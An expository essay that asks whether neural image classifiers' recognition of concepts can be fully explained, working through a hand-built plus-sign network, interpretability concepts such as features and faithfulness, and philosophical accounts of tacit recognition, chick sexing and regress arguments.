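# Can explicit explanations fully account for how a neural classifier recognises a concept?

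## How a classifier works and what a full explanation of it would be

A neural classifier is a computer program that takes an input, most often an image, and assigns it to one of several categories, or kinds, such as dog or wolf. Engineers write a procedure that adjusts a very large set of numbers until the program's answers agree with examples that people have labelled, so nobody writes down the rule for telling dogs from wolves. The finished program then sorts new images.

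Interpretability research studies what neural classifiers compute internally. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) pointed out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that anyone can inspect every number in the trained network, yet nobody could say how it classifies an image as a cat or a dog. Methods for looking inside networks have improved since then, but people still disagree about whether these methods can always produce an account of recognition that people could read and follow. The dispute involves philosophical arguments about recognition as well as measurements, and it is hard to judge without knowing what a classifier does and what would count as explaining it.

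### From pixels to a verdict

A computer stores a black-and-white image as a grid of numbers, one for each pixel. A neural network turns these numbers into a verdict in stages called layers, each made up of units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a fixed number called a weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant. It then applies a simple function to the total, commonly ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers as they are and replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the unit's activation, which serves as input to the next layer. The last layer produces a score for each kind, and the highest score gives the verdict. If the network only has to recognise one kind, it needs only one score, and a score above zero means yes.

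Without ReLU or a similar nonlinear function, a hundred layers could do no more than one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. With ReLU, a unit can stay at zero until enough of its inputs are present together.

The weights start as random numbers and are adjusted by training. The training procedure feeds in a labelled image, computes the scores, and measures how far they are from what the label requires. It then works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower this error, and shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. If a one-layer network gives too low a score to an image of a plus sign, for example, training raises the weights on the lit pixels but doesn't change those on the dark pixels, because a pixel with the value 0 contributes nothing to the score whatever its weight. After many such steps over many images,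 the scores mostly agree with the labels.

The label is the only information the training procedure receives about the kind, and nobody supplies a list of features such as ears, snouts and tails. Holmberg, Davidsson and Linde (2022), in *Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts*, describe what a network learns in this way as associations between data and a label. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Even AlexNet, a network from 2012 that classifies photographs, has 62 million adjustable numbers, according to *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020).

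### Two networks that recognise a plus sign

A network with hand-picked weights can be small enough to read. Its input could be a 3×3 image in which each pixel is 0 (dark) or 1 (lit). We label the pixels a, b, c in the top row, d, e, f in the middle row and g, h, i in the bottom row. There are 2⁹ = 512 such images, and exactly one is the plus sign, with b, d, e, f and h lit and the four corners dark.

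The first network, the *bar network*, has a middle layer of three units:

V = ReLU(b + e + h − 2)

H = ReLU(d + e + f − 2)

C = a + c + g + i

score = V + H − C − 1.5

The sum b + e + h reaches 3 only when the whole middle column is lit, and subtracting 2 leaves 1. With two or fewer pixels lit, the result is zero or negative, and ReLU makes it zero. V is therefore 1 for a complete vertical bar and 0 otherwise, and H works the same way for a horizontal bar. C counts the lit corners and needs no ReLU, since a count is never negative. Two bars and no corners give 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is above zero. Losing a bar or gaining a corner lowers the score by at least 1, which puts it below zero.

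The other network, the *tally network*, has no middle layer at all:

score = b + d + e + f + h − (a + c + g + i) − 4.5

When all five pixels in the cross are lit and no corner is, the score is 5 − 4.5 = 0.5. An unlit cross pixel or a lit corner lowers it to −0.5 or less.

| Image | V | H | C | Bar network's score | Tally network's score | Verdict of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plus sign | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | plus sign |
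| Vertical bar | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −1.5 | not a plus sign |
| Full square | 1 | 1 | 4 | −3.5 | −3.5 | not a plus sign |

The two networks produce the same output for all 512 images, but they compute it differently. "It looks for two bars" correctly describes the bar network but not the tally network, which computes no number that stands for a bar.

Because their mechanisms differ, the two networks can disagree once pixels are allowed to take shades of grey. If the centre of the plus sign is dimmed to 0.7, V and H in the bar network both fall to 0.7, because the centre pixel belongs to both bars. The score is then 1.4 − 1.5 = −0.1, and the image no longer passes. In the tally network the dimming is counted only once, so the score is 4.7 − 4.5 = 0.2 and the image still passes. This disagreement can be predicted from the networks' mechanisms, but not from the 512 verdicts alone.

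Such pairs also occur among networks that were not designed as illustrations. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so a single image shows its output for every pixel, and each unit's activity can also be shown as an image. One network came from an open-ended evolutionary search, and the other from ordinary training to reproduce the finished picture. Internally, the evolved network kept separate aspects of the picture largely separate, while the trained one split them into disconnected pieces and mixed the pieces together. Because these networks draw rather than classify, the comparison shows only that networks with the same output can work differently.

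He, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence closer to classification in *Same behavior, different mechanism*. They trained 30 networks to report whether a string of binary digits contains an odd or even number of ones, and all 30 were right every time. They then searched each network for the smallest set of units whose activity, when copied from one run into another, transferred the first run's answer more than nine times in ten. The set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

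Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, give reason to think that differences in mechanism can be measured. They hand-coded six networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two count to catch duplicates. The researchers generated 100 variants of each network, all at least 96% accurate, and compared the variants' internal activity without consulting the code. Their measure of agreement averaged 0.43 among the different sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

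### Features as units and as directions

A feature is a property of the input to which some part of a network responds. In the bar network, the vertical bar is a feature, and a single unit, V, responds to it. Larger image classifiers also contain units like this. Barez and colleagues report that in 2014 Zeiler and Fergus developed ways to visualise AlexNet's layers and found that the early layers detected edges, while later ones responded to increasingly complex patterns.

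A feature does not need a unit of its own, however. Treat the three activations V, H and C as the coordinates of a point in space. The number of complete bars in the image is V + H. No unit holds that number, but it corresponds to a direction in the space, the one in which V and H rise together. The view that networks in general store features in this way is the linear representation hypothesis, which *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces in its current form to work by Elhage and colleagues in 2022. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) writes it as an equation. For an input x, the list of activations a(x) in a layer is a weighted sum of feature directions:

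a(x) = f₁(x)·φ₁ + f₂(x)·φ₂ + … + fₙ(x)·φₙ

Here φ₁ is the direction for feature 1, and f₁(x) measures how strongly feature 1 is present in the input. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of different cat photographs, which would score high on features such as furriness and pointed ears, so their representations would be close together.

A layer can hold more feature directions than it has units. *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with five features in a layer of two units. The five directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. If features 1 and 2 are both present at full strength, measuring along direction 1 returns 1 + cos 72°, or about 1.31, instead of the correct value of 1. The extra 0.31 is interference from feature 2. Interference does little harm as long as few features are present at once,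 which the superposition hypothesis assumes. But each unit in such a layer takes part in several features, so researchers can't identify the features by listing what each unit responds to. They have to search for the directions with tools such as the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few features from a large list.

A unit or direction may respond to a property that does not affect the classifier's verdict. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adopts three tests from Jacqueline Harding, and V passes all of them. First, V carries information about the vertical bar, since it is 1 when the bar is complete and 0 when it is not. Second, the network uses that information, since forcing V to 0 when the input is a plus sign lowers the score from 0.5 to −0.5. Third, V can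 misrepresent the input. Forcing it to 1 when the input is a lone horizontal bar raises the score from −0.5 to 0.5, and the network classifies the bar as a plus sign. In the tally network, one could still calculate from the pixels whether a vertical bar is present, but there is no separate number for it that one could change.

### Four demands on an account

An *explicit* account states how recognition works in a way that someone could follow without already being able to recognise the kind. "The middle row and the middle column are lit and the corners are dark" qualifies because a person who had never seen a plus sign could apply it. Zhang and colleagues similarly distinguish if-then rules from saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influence the verdict. They class saliency maps as implicit explanations because the viewer has to look at the marked region and supply the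 explanation, for example by recognising the region as a snout.

An *informative* account is shorter than the network and does not presuppose the ability it explains. Lillicrap and Kording hold that, at least so far, compactness is necessary for anything they would call meaningful understanding. Their example is noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), which has 255,168 possible games but needs only three rules for unbeatable play. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, count the Linux source code as interpretable even though it might overwhelm a developer. Brevity is also not enough by itself. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that a zip file is shorter than the original but does not obviously help anyone understand it.

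A *complete* account leaves none of the classifier's verdicts unexplained. Scoring partial success on this demand is trickier than it looks. Consider the account "it always answers no". It agrees with the bar network on 511 of the 512 images, or 99.8%, and misses the only verdict of interest. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, offer a way of keeping the books honest. They add the length of an account to the length of the corrections that it would need in order to match the network:

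total length = length of the account + length of the corrections

"It always answers no" is very short, but its correction has to describe the plus sign, so the whole burden of explanation has moved into the second term. (Their own notion of a complete interpretation is stricter in another respect: every component of the network must receive an explanation that people can understand.)

A *faithful* account gives the same answers as the network and also describes how the network computes them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call agreement in outputs "behavioural faithfulness" and reserve "explanatory faithfulness" for accounts whose intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer. The two-bars account predicts values for V and H, and both predictions are right in the bar network. The tally network's verdicts always match the account's, but nothing in the network corresponds to V or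 H. An account of a real network is faithful to a certain precision and over a certain range of images.

Different accounts of the same network can pass the usual tests of faithfulness. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, the function that returns 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 different parts of the network that each did the job alone, and each part could be read as a sequence of logical steps in an average of 535.8 ways. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 working parts in the last layers alone. Such networks may still have a faithful account, but passing the tests is weaker evidence for an account than it first appears, because rivals with different steps can pass too.

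These demands conflict, and the accounts that are easiest to produce meet only some of them. The clearest example is the full list of weights. It is explicit, because anyone with enough paper could carry out the arithmetic, and it is complete and faithful, because it is the network. For the tally network, with nine weights and one constant, it is even a good explanation. For AlexNet it is 62 million numbers, which would take almost two years to read aloud at one per second, and the reader would finish with only the contents of the network's file and no further explanation of how it recognises dogs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare interpretability researchers to a physicist who has perfect knowledge of the fundamental particles and forces and can measure and manipulate each atom at will. They point out that it is not obvious how knowledge at that level leads to an understanding of what the whole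 system does.

The explanation "It has a dog detector" has the opposite problem. It is short and may well be true, if some unit or direction responds to dogs and the network's verdict depends on it. But someone who asked how the network recognises dogs has learnt only that a part of it does. Gauderis and colleagues similarly call it valid but trivial to describe a component as "a mathematical function". Breaking the concept into other properties is more informative. Holmberg and colleagues use the example of a zebra, which one can analyse as horse-like and striped. This analysis is informative provided that "horse-like" can itself be explained without relying on the ability to recognise horses.

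A third proposal is to describe a network by its architecture, its training goal and its learning procedure, and let the particular computations follow from these. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) reports this view, which Lillicrap and Kording favour for brains as well as machines. Such a description is compact only if it leaves out the training images. It explains how the recogniser came about. But a middle layer of three units can implement either the bar method or the tally method, so specifying that layer and the 512 labelled images is not enough to tell which method the network learned. To find out, someone would have to run the training and examine the resulting network.

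### A strong and a weak form of the question

The claim that classifiers can be explained has a strong and a weak form. The strong form is that for every network that recognises a kind, there is an explicit, informative, faithful and complete account of how it does so, which meets all four demands. The weak form is that for most kinds, there is an explicit, informative and faithful account that covers most of a network's classifications.

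Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a parallel pair of conjectures. Their Strong Principle of Explanatory Optimism holds that everything important for the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems is understandable to humans, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. The Weak Principle replaces "everything" with "most". Either principle could fail if networks rely on what they call alien concepts, which nobody could translate into human terms. They do not argue that either principle is true, but they say that interpretability research depends on the weak one. The division of labour in the field fits this, because only "ambitious" research needs anything like the strong principle. Barez and colleagues use that term for research that aims at complete understanding of a network's mechanisms, and distinguish it from "pragmatic" research, which aims at safety interventions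 and judges them by performance on proxy tasks.

A single exception is enough to refute the strong form, even an artificial one. An example would be a network that had memorised arbitrary labels for random images, if no account of it could be shorter than the list of what it had memorised. The weak form would survive that case and many others like it. A good account of one classifier, or of a hundred, lends some support to the weak form but cannot establish the strong one. An argument from the nature of recognition itself, if sound, would apply to dogs and plus signs alike and could refute both forms.

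The weak form is also vaguer, because "most of the verdicts" has no meaning until we choose the images. The explanation "it always answers no" accounts for nearly all of the bar network's verdicts over all 512 images. If half the images in the chosen set are plus signs, it accounts for only half the verdicts, no better than a coin toss.

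## Recognition by cues that the recogniser does not notice

Neural classifiers are not the only recognisers that cannot say how they do it. Most people can pick a friend's face out of a crowd, and few could write instructions that would let a stranger do the same. A common explanation is that they rely on cues without noticing them. A cue is a feature on which a recogniser's verdict depends, and the explanation makes four claims:

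1. The thing has cues, which someone could describe without naming the kind.
2. The recogniser's verdict depends on them, so changing them can change the verdict.
3. The recogniser does not notice them as cues. He may see them, but he does not know that he goes by them.
4. Someone else could find the cues and state them.

Suppose a woman can always tell which of her twin nephews is on the phone, but has no idea how. Someone studies recordings and finds that one twin pauses longer before answering. When a technician trims the pauses, she starts to mix the twins up. All four claims are true of her. If recognition always worked like this, in people or in networks, the recogniser's inability to explain it would not rule out an explicit account, because somebody else could supply one. But the claims need separate evidence, and the best-known cases support some of them much better than others.

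### Leibniz, Austin and Polanyi

In *Meditations on Knowledge, Truth and Ideas* (1684), Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz described what most translators call clear but confused knowledge. It is clear because it lets the knower recognise the thing again, but confused because the knower cannot list the marks that distinguish it. People recognise red but cannot explain it to a blind man, and painters can tell good work from bad but can say only that the bad work lacks a *je ne sais quoi*. An assayer, by contrast, has distinct knowledge of gold because he can list marks and tests for it.

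Leibniz held that the marks exist even when the knower cannot list them. He thought that seeing a colour consists in perceiving shapes and motions too small and numerous to attend to one by one, much as someone who looks at finely mixed yellow and blue powder sees green. Commentators dispute whether he thought anyone could state these marks. Puryear explains in *Was Leibniz Confused about Confusion?* that Leibniz's physical view of colour commits him to saying that physics could make our ideas of colours distinct, but that some commentators read him as frequently denying this.

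Even the assayer's list may rest on recognition that he cannot explain. He knows gold by its heaviness and colour, but he may have no list of marks for heaviness or for yellow. Leibniz called such knowledge inadequate. He did not know whether people ever have perfectly adequate knowledge, though he thought knowledge of numbers comes close. The regress objection starts from the idea that if recognising a thing always required recognising its marks, recognition could never begin.

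In *Other Minds* (1946), J. L. Austin considers a birdwatcher who is asked how he knows that a bird is a goldfinch. He may answer "from its red head" or "because it has a red head". Austin argued that "because" implies that the red head was all he needed to notice, and therefore that no other small British bird has a red head of any sort. "From" implies only that something about this red head is peculiar to goldfinches, and leaves open what it is. Austin thought that people fall back on "from" and "by" because the words any language has for classifying things are few and crude compared with the number of features that people can pick out. Nearly everyone can recognise the smell of tar, for example, but few can describe it except as the smell of tar.

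Austin's birdwatcher can explain his recognition better than Leibniz's observer of colours can. He has noticed the red head, knows that he relies on it, and can point to it. He lacks only a description of the shade or shape that makes it a goldfinch's head, which a colour chart might supply.

Michael Polanyi attributed the difficulty to attention. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962) he distinguished focal awareness, of what a person is attending to, from subsidiary awareness, of what the person relies on while attending to something else. Someone who recognises a face attends to the face and relies on its features. According to Polanyi, nobody can attend to a feature and rely on it at the same time, and a feature that someone isolates stops working as a clue and even looks different. Subsidiary awareness can be conscious. A skier racing downhill is intensely aware of controlling his body, but he could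 not say what principles he uses to keep his balance.

Polanyi accepted that outsiders can identify some of what a person relies on, as motion studies do for skilled movements. But he thought such studies were always incomplete, because a learner who has practised every fragment of a skill must still discover how to coordinate them. He made a similar point about faces. Witnesses chose the eyes, lips and chin closest to the suspect's from a British police file of 550 facial characteristics, and the resulting picture still served only as one clue among others. This shows the limits of that file, but a list that also covered the distances between the parts might do better.

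The clearest evidence that people use cues without noticing them comes from experiments on subception, which Polanyi cites. Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. People came to anticipate the shock when they saw those syllables, but picked out the wrong ones when questioned. The experimenters had chosen the cues, so they only had to find out whether people noticed them, whereas nobody knows in advance which cues a real expert uses.

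### Seeing white and taking it for snow

The Oxford philosopher H. H. Price thought that some recognition relies on no sign. In *Thinking and Experience* (1953), he used "primary recognition" for recognising a characteristic that is present in experience, such as whiteness. Taking the white stuff for snow by its whiteness is secondary recognition, because the whiteness is a sign of something the person does not perceive at that moment. C. D. Broad's review of the book in *Critical Notes* (1954) explains that secondary recognition depends on an association that past experience has built between the look of a thing and its other properties. Snow looks cold because the person feels no transition from its look to its coldness.

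Price held that secondary recognition can go wrong but primary recognition cannot. Someone may mistake a grey lump for lead. But if he notices its greyness and the greyness feels familiar, on Price's view he has recognised the greyness, even if he has never met it before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Habberley Price* rejects this as hard to accept, because it makes an apparent sense of familiarity enough for recognition.

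The whiteness of snow is a cue that people usually notice. Price's distinction is relevant to unnoticed cues mainly because he allowed that primary recognition can take in something highly complex, such as the look by which we recognise a friend, even if we cannot name or picture that look. Leibniz would have said that the look has marks we cannot list. Price could have agreed that it has parts while denying that we use them as signs.

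Broad objected to the other half of the distinction. Price required that a person also be able to recognise primarily whatever a sign stands for, and have done so in the past. Coldness meets this condition, because people can feel it. Broad could not see how lead meets it. Whether something is lead depends partly on how it behaves and what it causes, which no one can take in just by having it in front of him. The same objection applies to snow itself, as opposed to its whiteness and coldness, and to the sex of a newly hatched chick. Someone who learns to tell male chicks from females must be linking a look to a teacher's verdict, because he has never perceived maleness directly, and the teacher may have had to cut the bird open to be sure.

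### What chick sexers look at

Egg producers want to separate female chicks from males on the first day, to avoid feeding males, which never lay, but the rooster's comb appears only after a month. Professional sexers therefore squeeze open the chick's vent and look at a pinhead-sized bump inside it called the "bead". *Excess Cockerels in the Context of Legal Regulations, Animal Welfare and the Bioeconomy* (2026) reports that this is still the main technique in commercial laying-hen hatcheries. Philosophers and psychologists use sexers as a standard example of people who recognise by cues they cannot name.

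Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tried to find out what expert chick sexers see. Over almost two decades, Biederman had occasionally tried to tell males from females in a published set of 18 pictures, and had failed. He and Shiffrar watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the critical area in each picture. They saw that the circled beads were convex in males and flat or concave in females. They showed Carlson a sketch of the two shapes, and he agreed that the difference was diagnostic.

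They then tested whether people taught this contrast could sort the pictures as experts do. They asked 36 students and faculty members with no experience to sort the 18 pictures, telling them that half were male but not which answers were right. About half of these novices then spent roughly a minute reading a sheet that described where to find the bead. It compared the male bead to a ball or a watermelon and described the female bead as pointed or flattish. All 36 novices sorted the pictures again in a new order. Five professionals, who had worked full-time as sexers for an average of 24 years, also sorted them.

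The novices who received instruction averaged 60.5% correct before it and 84% after. Those who sorted twice without instruction did not improve, going from 59.0% to 54.1%. The professionals averaged 72%.

Biederman and Shiffrar also compared how many novices and professionals got each picture right. The correlation between the two groups' scores rose from 0.21 before the instruction to 0.82 after it. Squaring these correlations shows that the novices' scores now predicted about 67% of the variation in the professionals' scores, up from 4%. The novices had started to make the same mistakes as the professionals. All five professionals mistook one female for a male. The angle of that picture makes a concave bead look convex, so people who judge by the curve of the bead would be expected to make this mistake.

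Much of the remaining third may reflect noise in the professionals' scores rather than cues that the sheet left out. When Biederman and Shiffrar split the five professionals at random into two groups, the groups' scores correlated at only 0.57. By the standard correction for such splits (the Spearman–Brown formula), even a perfect measure of which pictures professionals find hard would correlate with these five people's scores at only about 0.85. The observed correlation of 0.82 is close to that limit, though all these figures are rough because there were so few professionals and pictures.

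The evidence that the professionals relied on the curve is good but indirect, since nobody altered a bead to see whether their verdicts changed. The experiment also cannot show which part of the instruction helped. The sheet described the bead's location and shape and said that male genitals are usually larger, and no group received only one of these hints. The researchers also did not assign novices to the two groups at random; the instructed ones came from one university and the uninstructed ones from another.

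The pictures were also atypical, because the poultry scientist who first published them had chosen rare and difficult types. Weighting each picture by how common its type is raises the professionals' score to 84.1% and the instructed novices' to 89.8%. At work, professionals are more than 98% accurate. Biederman and Shiffrar suspected that much of the difference comes from handling a live chick, because a sexer can vary the pressure until the bead's shape shows. They thought it highly unlikely that the novices, who had learned to classify pictures, could match professionals on the job.

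The sexers reported taking 2.4 months on average to reach 95% accuracy, but years to master the rare "types". One counted 45 types for each sex, and another had heard of more than 1,000. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that when the curve of the bead is not apparent, experts match the chick to a type they remember and use contours that matter only for that type. If so, an explicit account of their skill would be a short rule for most chicks and a long list of exceptions for the rest.

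Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, repeats the popular story that sexers often have no idea how they decide, and quotes one who said "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel". But the sexers whom Biederman and Shiffrar interviewed said they looked for the bead, and some described males as "round" and females as "pointy". None of them remembered seeing a simple diagram of the two shapes in their training, and they had learned by sorting live birds that experts then checked. So they knew where to look and partly knew what to look for, but nobody had given them a rule that a beginner could use within a minute. They resemble Austin's birdwatcher more than they resemble the people who misidentified the nonsense syllables.

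The philosopher Robert Brandom tells a more dramatic version, which he presents as hearsay, in which the sexers believe that they go by sight but research has shown that they go by smell. Biederman and Shiffrar never mention smell, and their results count against Brandom's version. Professionals working from photographs, which have no smell, never misclassified the most common types, which made up more than half of each sex in a count of 10,000 chicks. Sight is therefore enough for these chicks, though smell, like touch, might still contribute something with live birds.

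People have farmed poultry for millennia, but no one found a way to see the sex of a day-old chick until the 1920s, even though the contrast is simple. Horsey's explanation is that people can learn cues without being aware of it, but only from things they pay attention to, and nothing naturally draws attention to the bead. Training directs their attention there, and they then learn the cues unconsciously. This would explain why exposure alone does not produce chick sexers and why trained experts still struggle to say what they learned.

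### Recognition of a whole, and recognition without cues

A recogniser may also be unable to name his cues for other reasons. He may recognise the thing as a whole, so that no part of it is a cue by itself. Or he may recognise the kind directly, without relying on anything simpler.

Birdwatchers call the overall impression that a species gives its "jizz". Experienced birdwatchers can often name a bird by its jizz when it is too far away, or gone too quickly, for them to make out separate features. Horsey tells of a crowd that gathered to see a distant wading bird whose jizz nobody recognised. When it landed nearby, it turned out to be a very common species that had lost its tail. The familiar impression had evidently depended on the tail, but this does not show that birdwatchers used the tail as a separate cue, because losing it also changed the bird's overall appearance.

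Horsey nevertheless thinks that experts use cues, and his main argument comes from reading. Skilled readers feel that they take in whole words at a glance. In experiments by Van Orden and colleagues, people saw a word on a screen and answered a question about it, such as "Is it a flower?" They often said yes to "rows", because it sounds like "rose". Horsey concludes that readers convert letters into sounds without noticing, and that recognition that feels like grasping a whole can rest on separate cues.

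The "rows" example alone does not show that readers work from letters, because a reader could recognise "rows" as a whole word, recall its sound, and only then confuse it with "rose". But the experiments also used strings that sound like words without being words, as "roze" would. A reader has no stored whole for a string he has never seen, so he has to build its sound from its letters. Feeling that one recognises something as a whole is therefore poor evidence against the use of cues. It is less certain that people recognise birds and chicks in the same way, since words are made of a small set of separate letters and children learn to read by learning those letters.

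Research on birdwatchers does not settle whether experts recognise a bird as a whole or from several separate cues. *Studying real-world perceptual expertise* (Shen, Mack and Palmeri, 2014) notes that birdwatchers had been a favourite subject of research on perceptual expertise for over two decades. Experts find it hard to ignore irrelevant parts of the objects they know well, which psychologists call the composite effect. *A perceptual field test in object experts using gaze-contingent eye tracking* adds that bird experts make more use of information away from the point where they are looking than novices do. Both results could mean that experts recognise the whole, but they could also mean that experts pick up several cues at once where novices pick up one or two, and the researchers suggest this second explanation for the composite effect. The way a bird flies is plausibly part of its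 jizz, but *Bird expertise does not increase motion sensitivity to bird flight motion* found that 20 experts were no more sensitive to flight motion than 20 novices of similar age and education.

The speed with which people recognise familiar kinds gives some support to direct recognition. Shevlin, in *The Varieties of Categorization and the Perception-Cognition Debate*, discusses an experiment in which Grill-Spector and Kanwisher flashed pictures for between 17 and 200 milliseconds. People could tell that a picture showed a car as quickly and accurately as they could tell that it showed any object at all. If they had first seen an object and then worked out what it was, naming its kind should have taken longer. This is evidence against conscious inference but not against cues, because the visual system could process cues before the person is aware of seeing anything. Shevlin thinks people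 probably learn new visual categories by abstracting from colours and shapes.

Recognition by sight requires some visual cue, because nobody could tell two chicks apart by looking if both sent exactly the same light to the eye. The view that no cue is needed is defensible if it means that the viewer's judgement tracks the kind itself, and that no simpler description of what the eye receives would predict that judgement.

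### An experiment that could separate the three

Biederman and Shiffrar changed what people knew about the pictures, but to separate the three accounts, an experimenter would need to change the pictures themselves. She could edit a photograph of a male chick so that the bead is large or small, and convex or concave, in every combination, and then ask expert sexers to judge each version. The invented percentages below show how often the experts might answer "male" on each account.

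| Bead in the edited picture | Separate cues | Recognition of a whole | Direct recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large and convex | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Small and convex | 70% | 10% | 90% |
| Large and concave | 30% | 10% | 90% |
| Small and concave | 10% | 90% | 90% |

If the experts use separate cues, a convex bead adds 60 percentage points whatever its size. If they recognise a whole, the effect of the curve depends on the bead's size. In this example, a convex curve adds 80 points for a large bead and subtracts 80 for a small one, so an experimenter who ignored size would conclude that the curve made no difference. If the experts recognise the sex directly, changing the bead's curve or size has no effect.

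A result like the one in the middle column would not rule out an explicit account, because anyone could follow the rule "large and convex, or small and concave". Recognition of a whole becomes an obstacle to such an account only if the classification depends on so many combinations of features that no rule is much shorter than a list of all the pictures. Direct recognition is harder to establish than either alternative, because classifications that do not depend on size or curve may depend on some other feature that nobody thought to edit.

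The experimenter would also have to find out which cues the sexers had noticed. She could show them pairs of edited pictures and ask which edits would change their verdict. Asking them to describe their cues would not be enough, since someone may know which cue he uses but, like Austin's birdwatcher, lack the words for it. A sexer who predicts correctly which edits would change his verdict has noticed the cue. If he says that the curve makes no difference but his verdicts change with it, he is using a cue that he has not noticed.

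## The regress objection and where the regress stops

The regress objection is that explaining recognition by cues leaves the recognition of the cues themselves unexplained. If a man recognises a dog by its snout, we still have to explain how he recognises the snout. If he recognises the snout by its outline, we then have to explain how he recognises the outline. If every act of recognition required another one before it, he could never begin. The objection applies equally to a network that recognises plus signs by their bars.

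### What the argument proves

The objection has four premises:

1. To recognise something as a member of a kind, a recogniser must first recognise some feature that marks the kind.
2. Recognising a feature is itself recognition, because it means recognising the thing as one of those that have the feature.
3. The chain of features never loops back to an earlier link.
4. No recogniser can complete an endless series of recognitions in which each has to wait for another.

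Together these premises imply that nobody ever recognises anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* treats a regress as an easy case when the principles behind it also lead to a contradiction, because then we don't have to decide whether an infinite series is objectionable in itself. The regress objection is nearly as easy, because its premises contradict the fact that people recognise dogs, so at least one premise is false.

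The premises that rule out loops and endless series are hard to reject. A man might use a face to make out a blurred snout and the snout to make out the face, but if he had to recognise each before the other, he could recognise neither. He also recognises a dog in a fraction of a second, which leaves no time for an endless series. Recognising fur also seems to be a case of recognition. That leaves the claim that recognition must always start from a feature the recogniser has already recognised. If this claim is false, some recognition does not rest on recognising a feature.

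We cannot tell from this conclusion where the regress stops. People might recognise dogs by their snouts and snouts by their outlines, and recognise outlines without recognising anything further. Such recognition may still have an explanation. Psychologists can study how a child learns her first words, even though she cannot learn them from definitions, which she would need other words to read.

### Plato, Ryle and Wittgenstein

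In Plato's *Theaetetus*, Socrates describes a theory he says he heard as if in a dream. It holds that everything consists of elements, which people can perceive and name but cannot give an account of. A complex thing has an account, which weaves together the names of its elements. For example, the account of the first syllable of Socrates' name is "S and O", but Theaetetus can give no account of S except that it is a noise like a hiss. The theory also holds that knowledge requires an account, so people can know the syllable but not its letters.

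Socrates objects that if the syllable is just its two letters, nobody can know it without knowing both. If it is a single new thing with no parts, it has no more of an account than a letter does. He adds that children learning to read start by learning to tell the letters apart, and come to know them more clearly than the syllables. The dream theory is right that accounts end somewhere. Its mistake may be to assume that people can know a thing only by having an account of it, since a child can know a letter by being able to pick it out.

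Gilbert Ryle used a regress argument in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) to attack what he called the Intellectualist Legend, the view that people act intelligently only if they first do some theorising, such as consulting a rule. Tanney (2009) explains in *Ryle's Regress and Cognitive Science* that consulting a rule is itself something people can do well or badly. A cook may misread a recipe or apply it to the wrong dish. If every intelligent act required consulting a rule, she would have to consult a rule for using recipes before using one, and before that a rule for using that rule, and so on. Tanney adds in *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) that making the rules unconscious does not help, because it remains a mystery why the unconscious operations succeed.

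Philosophers still dispute whether Ryle's argument works. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in 2001 that people can use knowledge without first contemplating it, as when someone turns a doorknob while thinking about something else. Cath (2013) defends their criticism in *Regarding a Regress*. He also builds what he considers the most basic and plausible version of the argument, and concludes that it fails too. Stanley and Williamson's reply suggests that, in recognition, people may similarly be able to use a feature without first recognising it.

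Ludwig Wittgenstein doubted that recognising a thing always involves comparing it with something. In the *Blue Book*, which he dictated in the 1930s, he argues that a man told to fetch a red flower need not carry a red image in his mind and look for a flower that matches it. If he always needed such an image to follow an order, then a man told to imagine a red patch would first have to imagine another red patch to use as a pattern, and he could never start. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein adds that a man who walks into his own room knows his desk, although he does not normally compare it with a picture of it.

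These remarks count against comparison as something the recogniser does, but they do not rule out a mechanism that measures how well an input matches a stored pattern. The tally network from the plus-sign example is such a mechanism. It multiplies each of the five pixels in the cross by 1 and each corner by −1, so its nine weights form a picture of a plus sign. The network does not have to recognise this picture to use it, because the multiplication works whether or not anyone sees that the weights form a cross.

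H. H. Price's distinction between primary and secondary recognition could also stop the regress, since he thought that people recognise whiteness without relying on a sign of it. But neither Broad nor the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a regress argument to him when describing his work on recognition. According to Broad, Price claims only that secondary recognition depends on primary recognition of a sign. In the encyclopedia's account, Price comes closest to a regress when he says that recognising words cannot depend on already having a language, because people must learn to recognise words to learn a language.

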